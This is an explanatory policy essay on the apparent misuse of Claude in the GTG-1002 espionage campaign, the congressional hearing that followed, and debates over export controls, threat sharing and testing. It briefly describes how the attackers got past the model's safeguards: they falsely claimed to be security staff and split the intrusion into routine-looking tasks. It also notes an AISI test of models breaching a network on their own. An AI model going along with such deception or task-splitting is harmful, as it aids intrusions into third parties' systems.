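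AISI had given the network stronger security controls than its earlier ranges and had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. Other conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The test also had a definite goal, whereas GTG-1002's operators needed Claude to recognise which documents were valuable, which it sometimes got wrong. Despite their errors, the best models can evidently now get through a fairly well-secured network on their own. The test did not show whether they could do it unnoticed or judge correctly what was worth stealing.

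## How the disclosure was used in policy debates

The disclosure started a political argument the same day. According to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, urged people on X to "wake the f up" and warned that "this is going to destroy us" unless AI regulation became "a national priority tomorrow". Yann LeCun replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that bend regulation to their own benefit. He accused them of scaring the public with "dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence".

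Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Warns of AI-Driven Hacking Campaign Linked to China* (2025) pointed out that LeCun advocated Meta's open-source systems, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, whereas Anthropic keeps the key components of its models private. Both sides therefore had a commercial stake in the outcome. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had no tie to Meta but had also accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in pursuit of regulatory capture, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

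Murphy's point was reasonable, since a private company's safeguards had failed to stop several break-ins and the public depended on that company for nearly everything it knew about them. But his post did not name a rule that would have helped. A ban on using AI for hacking would have added little, because Anthropic already prohibited it and the attackers lied to get around that policy.

LeCun's accusation concerned Anthropic's motives, which don't determine whether its findings were true. The attackers had also used a closed model, so the case was an odd one to use against open models. LeCun's worry still had some basis, because Anthropic caught the group by monitoring how people used Claude, which the developer of a downloadable model can't do. Someone could easily use that difference to argue for restricting open models, but Graham did not do so in testimony to Congress a month later. Graham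 endorsed only one set of rules for AI developers, a "light-touch" transparency standard under which the largest companies, including Anthropic, would disclose how they test for and reduce national security risks.

### Congress takes up the case

On 26 November 2025, three Republican chairmen on the House Homeland Security Committee invited Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum XChange to a joint subcommittee hearing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reported that they had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Graham testified for Anthropic at the hearing on 17 December.

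The chairmen explained their reasons in the letters, which appear in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). They thought the case showed what a well-resourced state could do with American AI products that anyone can buy, even when the provider had strong safeguards. They also feared that attackers would combine AI with future quantum computers, stealing encrypted data now and decrypting it later. Nothing Anthropic has described in the GTG-1002 campaign depended on quantum computing.

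On 2 December, Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. They urged him to keep coordinating with Congress and other federal agencies (Hassan and Ernst, 2025).

Politicians and commentators gave different accounts of whom the hackers had attacked. Hassan and Ernst wrote of 30 entities, including government agencies in multiple countries. The committee's press release described an attack "against the U.S. company", although nobody had broken into Anthropic. At the hearing, Representative Magaziner called it a cyberattack "against our country", and the Republican chairman Andy Ogles called it an attempt to undermine the United States. Lee's article for the security training organisation SANS, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, put the number of US targets at about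 30.

Graham's written testimony contradicts that figure, describing the targets as roughly 30 systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". Anthropic has not named the companies, so some may well be American, but the public evidence does not show an attack aimed at the United States in particular.

Democrats on the committee also cited the campaign to criticize the Trump administration's staffing cuts. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said Anthropic's report showed how quickly technology changes cybersecurity, and complained that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, had lost hundreds of employees that year. The cuts may have weakened the agency, but the campaign is not evidence that they did, because neither Anthropic nor Graham described any failure by the agency.

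### What Anthropic asked for

Graham first asked for more government testing of AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was already testing Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement. Graham wanted Congress to write CAISI's role into law and expand it. In later written answers to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham asked for permanent authorisation and the resources to develop new tests.

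The campaign only modestly supports this. Officials can learn from testing that a model is good at hacking, which would help them prepare, but not who will misuse it or how. CAISI's existing tests did not prevent the campaign, though Graham did not say whether the version of Claude the attackers used had gone through them.

Graham's second request, for stronger channels to share threat intelligence, has a better case. A group that loses its Claude accounts can try another company's model, so a quick warning to other developers could stop it from resuming. Graham wanted channels between AI companies and the government like those that serve critical infrastructure such as power and water. They would carry warnings about new model capabilities before an attack as well as evidence after one. When asked whether sharing was happening fast enough, Graham said it "should always happen faster and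 more."

Graham could say little about what was wrong with the existing channels. Josh Brecheen, the other subcommittee chairman, asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, and Graham offered to follow up. Graham also did not know how much the department could see of such incidents. The request for a new channel was plausible, but Congress did not learn what one would need to fix.

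Third, Graham wanted defenders to have AI. Anthropic had already supplied its models to many of the world's largest cybersecurity companies and released a tool that checks software for flaws and suggests fixes. Graham asked the government to identify the infrastructure that most needed protection. The request suited Anthropic's business, since defenders would be paying customers, but that does not make it wrong.

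A more serious difficulty is that organisations are slow to repair flaws once they are found. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who also testified, cited Verizon figures showing that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, with a median repair time of 32 days. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of flaws on the government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities within a median of five days. AI that only finds more flaws could add to the backlog of repairs. Google's witness, Royal Hansen, made the same point and described an AI agent that Google was developing to write repairs as well as find flaws.

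### The argument about chips

Graham's fourth request was to keep advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, out of China. In the written answers, Graham called this "the single most important structural safeguard we have". The argument runs as follows:

1. The attackers used an American model because American models were the best available.
2. They were the best partly because US export controls had limited China's access to the chips needed to train such models.
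3. Because the attackers had to use Anthropic's systems, Anthropic could detect them, ban them and warn others.
4. With enough advanced chips, Chinese companies could train models that are just as good at hacking and have no American safeguards.
5. Attackers would then use those models, and American companies would no longer see them at work.

The campaign supports the third step best. Anthropic found the group through the group's use of Claude, although only after some intrusions had succeeded. The first step is an inference about the attackers' motives. Graham stated it as fact in one part of the written testimony, but in another said that the attackers "likely" used Claude for its coding and agentic abilities. On the second step, Graham asserted that American policy had produced the lead but gave the committee no evidence to separate the effect of chip controls from that of money, talent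 or research.

Graham also weakened the argument by warning that many models then available "could soon be able to conduct such an attack". If some of those models were downloadable, attackers could use them without a provider monitoring them, even if China acquired no more chips. Export controls might then only delay the loss of visibility. Graham seemed to have a delay in mind, having stressed in the testimony the importance of keeping the American lead during 2026 and 2027.

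The last step is overstated if it means that nobody would notice such attacks. Victims can still find intruders in their own networks, whichever model the intruders use, and security firms such as Volexity can still study the attacks. But no provider would have a record of what the attackers asked for or be able to cut them off.

Magaziner applied the argument to President Trump's recent agreement to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China. He asked why the United States would supply them to a government that had just carried out an AI-powered cyberattack, and wanted to withhold them at least until there was a way to verify that nobody would use them for more attacks. Shri Thanedar, another Democrat, had already criticized the sale. Magaziner invited anyone in the room to defend it, and nobody did. Coates agreed with the concern. Ogles later called the chips a reason to pause and think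 about what to share, and suggested discussing it in another setting.

The campaign supports Magaziner's case less directly than the exchange implied. GTG-1002 used an American model running on American infrastructure, so restrictions on chip sales could not have stopped it. If Anthropic's attribution is right, the case does show that a group working for the Chinese state will use AI for espionage when it can, which is a reason for caution about giving China more computing power. How much the H200s would add to China's hacking ability depends on how many Nvidia sells and what Chinese companies could already build or buy.

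Verification would also be hard. The attackers misused a general programming tool, and a model that can be used this way takes the same chips and much the same training as one that helps honest programmers. An inspector who confirmed that a Chinese company was training a coding assistant would not have ruled out its use in an attack like this one.

### Information sharing, safeguards and state laws

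Members of both parties wanted companies to share more information about threats. Thanedar and Thompson called for a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits and other legal risks when they share threat data under its rules. Hansen and Coates also supported renewal. The law does not require companies to share, so it would not have forced Anthropic to publish the indicators that outside researchers wanted.

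CISA 2015 lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, the day before Anthropic's disclosure. The renewal lasted only until 30 January 2026, and the law then lapsed again for several days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The law firm noted that repeated lapses and short renewals make it hard for companies to plan. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported another extension, to 11 December 2026.

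A longer renewal has stalled in the Senate. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported in early November that only the House version of the annual defence bill would renew CISA 2015 for ten years. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, insists that any long renewal must also restrict the federal cybersecurity agency, whose past work he considers a threat to free speech. The Trump administration wants a renewal without such conditions. In a letter to Congress, thirty-five business groups asked for the ten-year renewal, arguing that AI now finds and exploits flaws "at machine speed". The letter refers to "recent incidents", but Starks does not connect it to GTG-1002.

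Magaziner asked the witnesses whether the country should set baseline safeguards for commercial AI products. Hansen replied by describing Google's published security framework and an industry coalition that shares ways to implement it. Both are voluntary, so his answer avoided the question. Republicans were more doubtful that rules would work. Morgan Luttrell thought AI was moving too fast for Congress to regulate, and Brecheen expected attackers to get the technology elsewhere if American companies blocked them.

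In August 2026, review of new models before release was still voluntary under Executive Order 14409. That month Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats criticised the administration's standards for judging a model's national security risk as opaque. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), they argued that case-by-case regulation would not be enough. Later that year IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, judged the chance of AI safety legislation before the November election remote. By then Congress had newer incidents to discuss, including a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was planning an investigation into OpenAI's role in that attack.

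LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, said a recent executive order would overturn state AI regulations deemed burdensome, and asked Coates about the risks of letting AI develop unregulated. Coates favoured clear rules and transparency but warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow companies down. Neither used the campaign as evidence, and it would not have helped much, because an attack that crosses many borders supports having national rules but does not justify removing state rules before national ones exist.

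### Testing and access for defenders

Policy analysts drew narrower lessons than most of the politicians. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, called the campaign a notable development but said its actual impact was unknown. It stressed that Claude Code could not have run such an operation without the attackers' framework. IAPS therefore recommended that developers, government agencies and outside evaluators test models with similar offensive software under realistic conditions. This recommendation follows closely from the case and improves on Graham's general request for more testing, because testing a model alone could seriously underestimate what attackers can do with it.

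IAPS was less consistent about the victims, describing the targets as "well-defended" but also writing that AI had helped the attackers exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems or default passwords. Anthropic has not published enough about the victims to show which description fits. IAPS's practical advice depends on the second description. If agents mainly exploit old weaknesses, basic security still works, and it makes sense to keep CISA 2015 and the federal grants that help state and local governments protect their networks.

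IAPS also recommended "differential access", which means giving defenders priority in using the most capable AI. It wanted this priority for software developers, security firms and operators of critical infrastructure. In 2026, Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, and other lawmakers took up a similar idea in a letter to Cairncross. They asked him for a plan to expand controlled access for trusted defenders and to handle the large number of flaws that AI was finding. They cited Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, as their example rather than the 2025 campaign.

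Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals, which Guru and colleagues described in June 2026, applies a similar idea. It addresses GTG-1002's methods better than the company's real-time blocking of prohibited requests, because the group's operators only had to claim that they worked for security firms. With a check, they would have needed to fake an identity or take over a real defender's account. But checking the user doesn't establish that a network's owner has agreed to a test. The check also applies only to requests that Anthropic recognises as risky, and the attackers had divided their work into tasks that looked routine.
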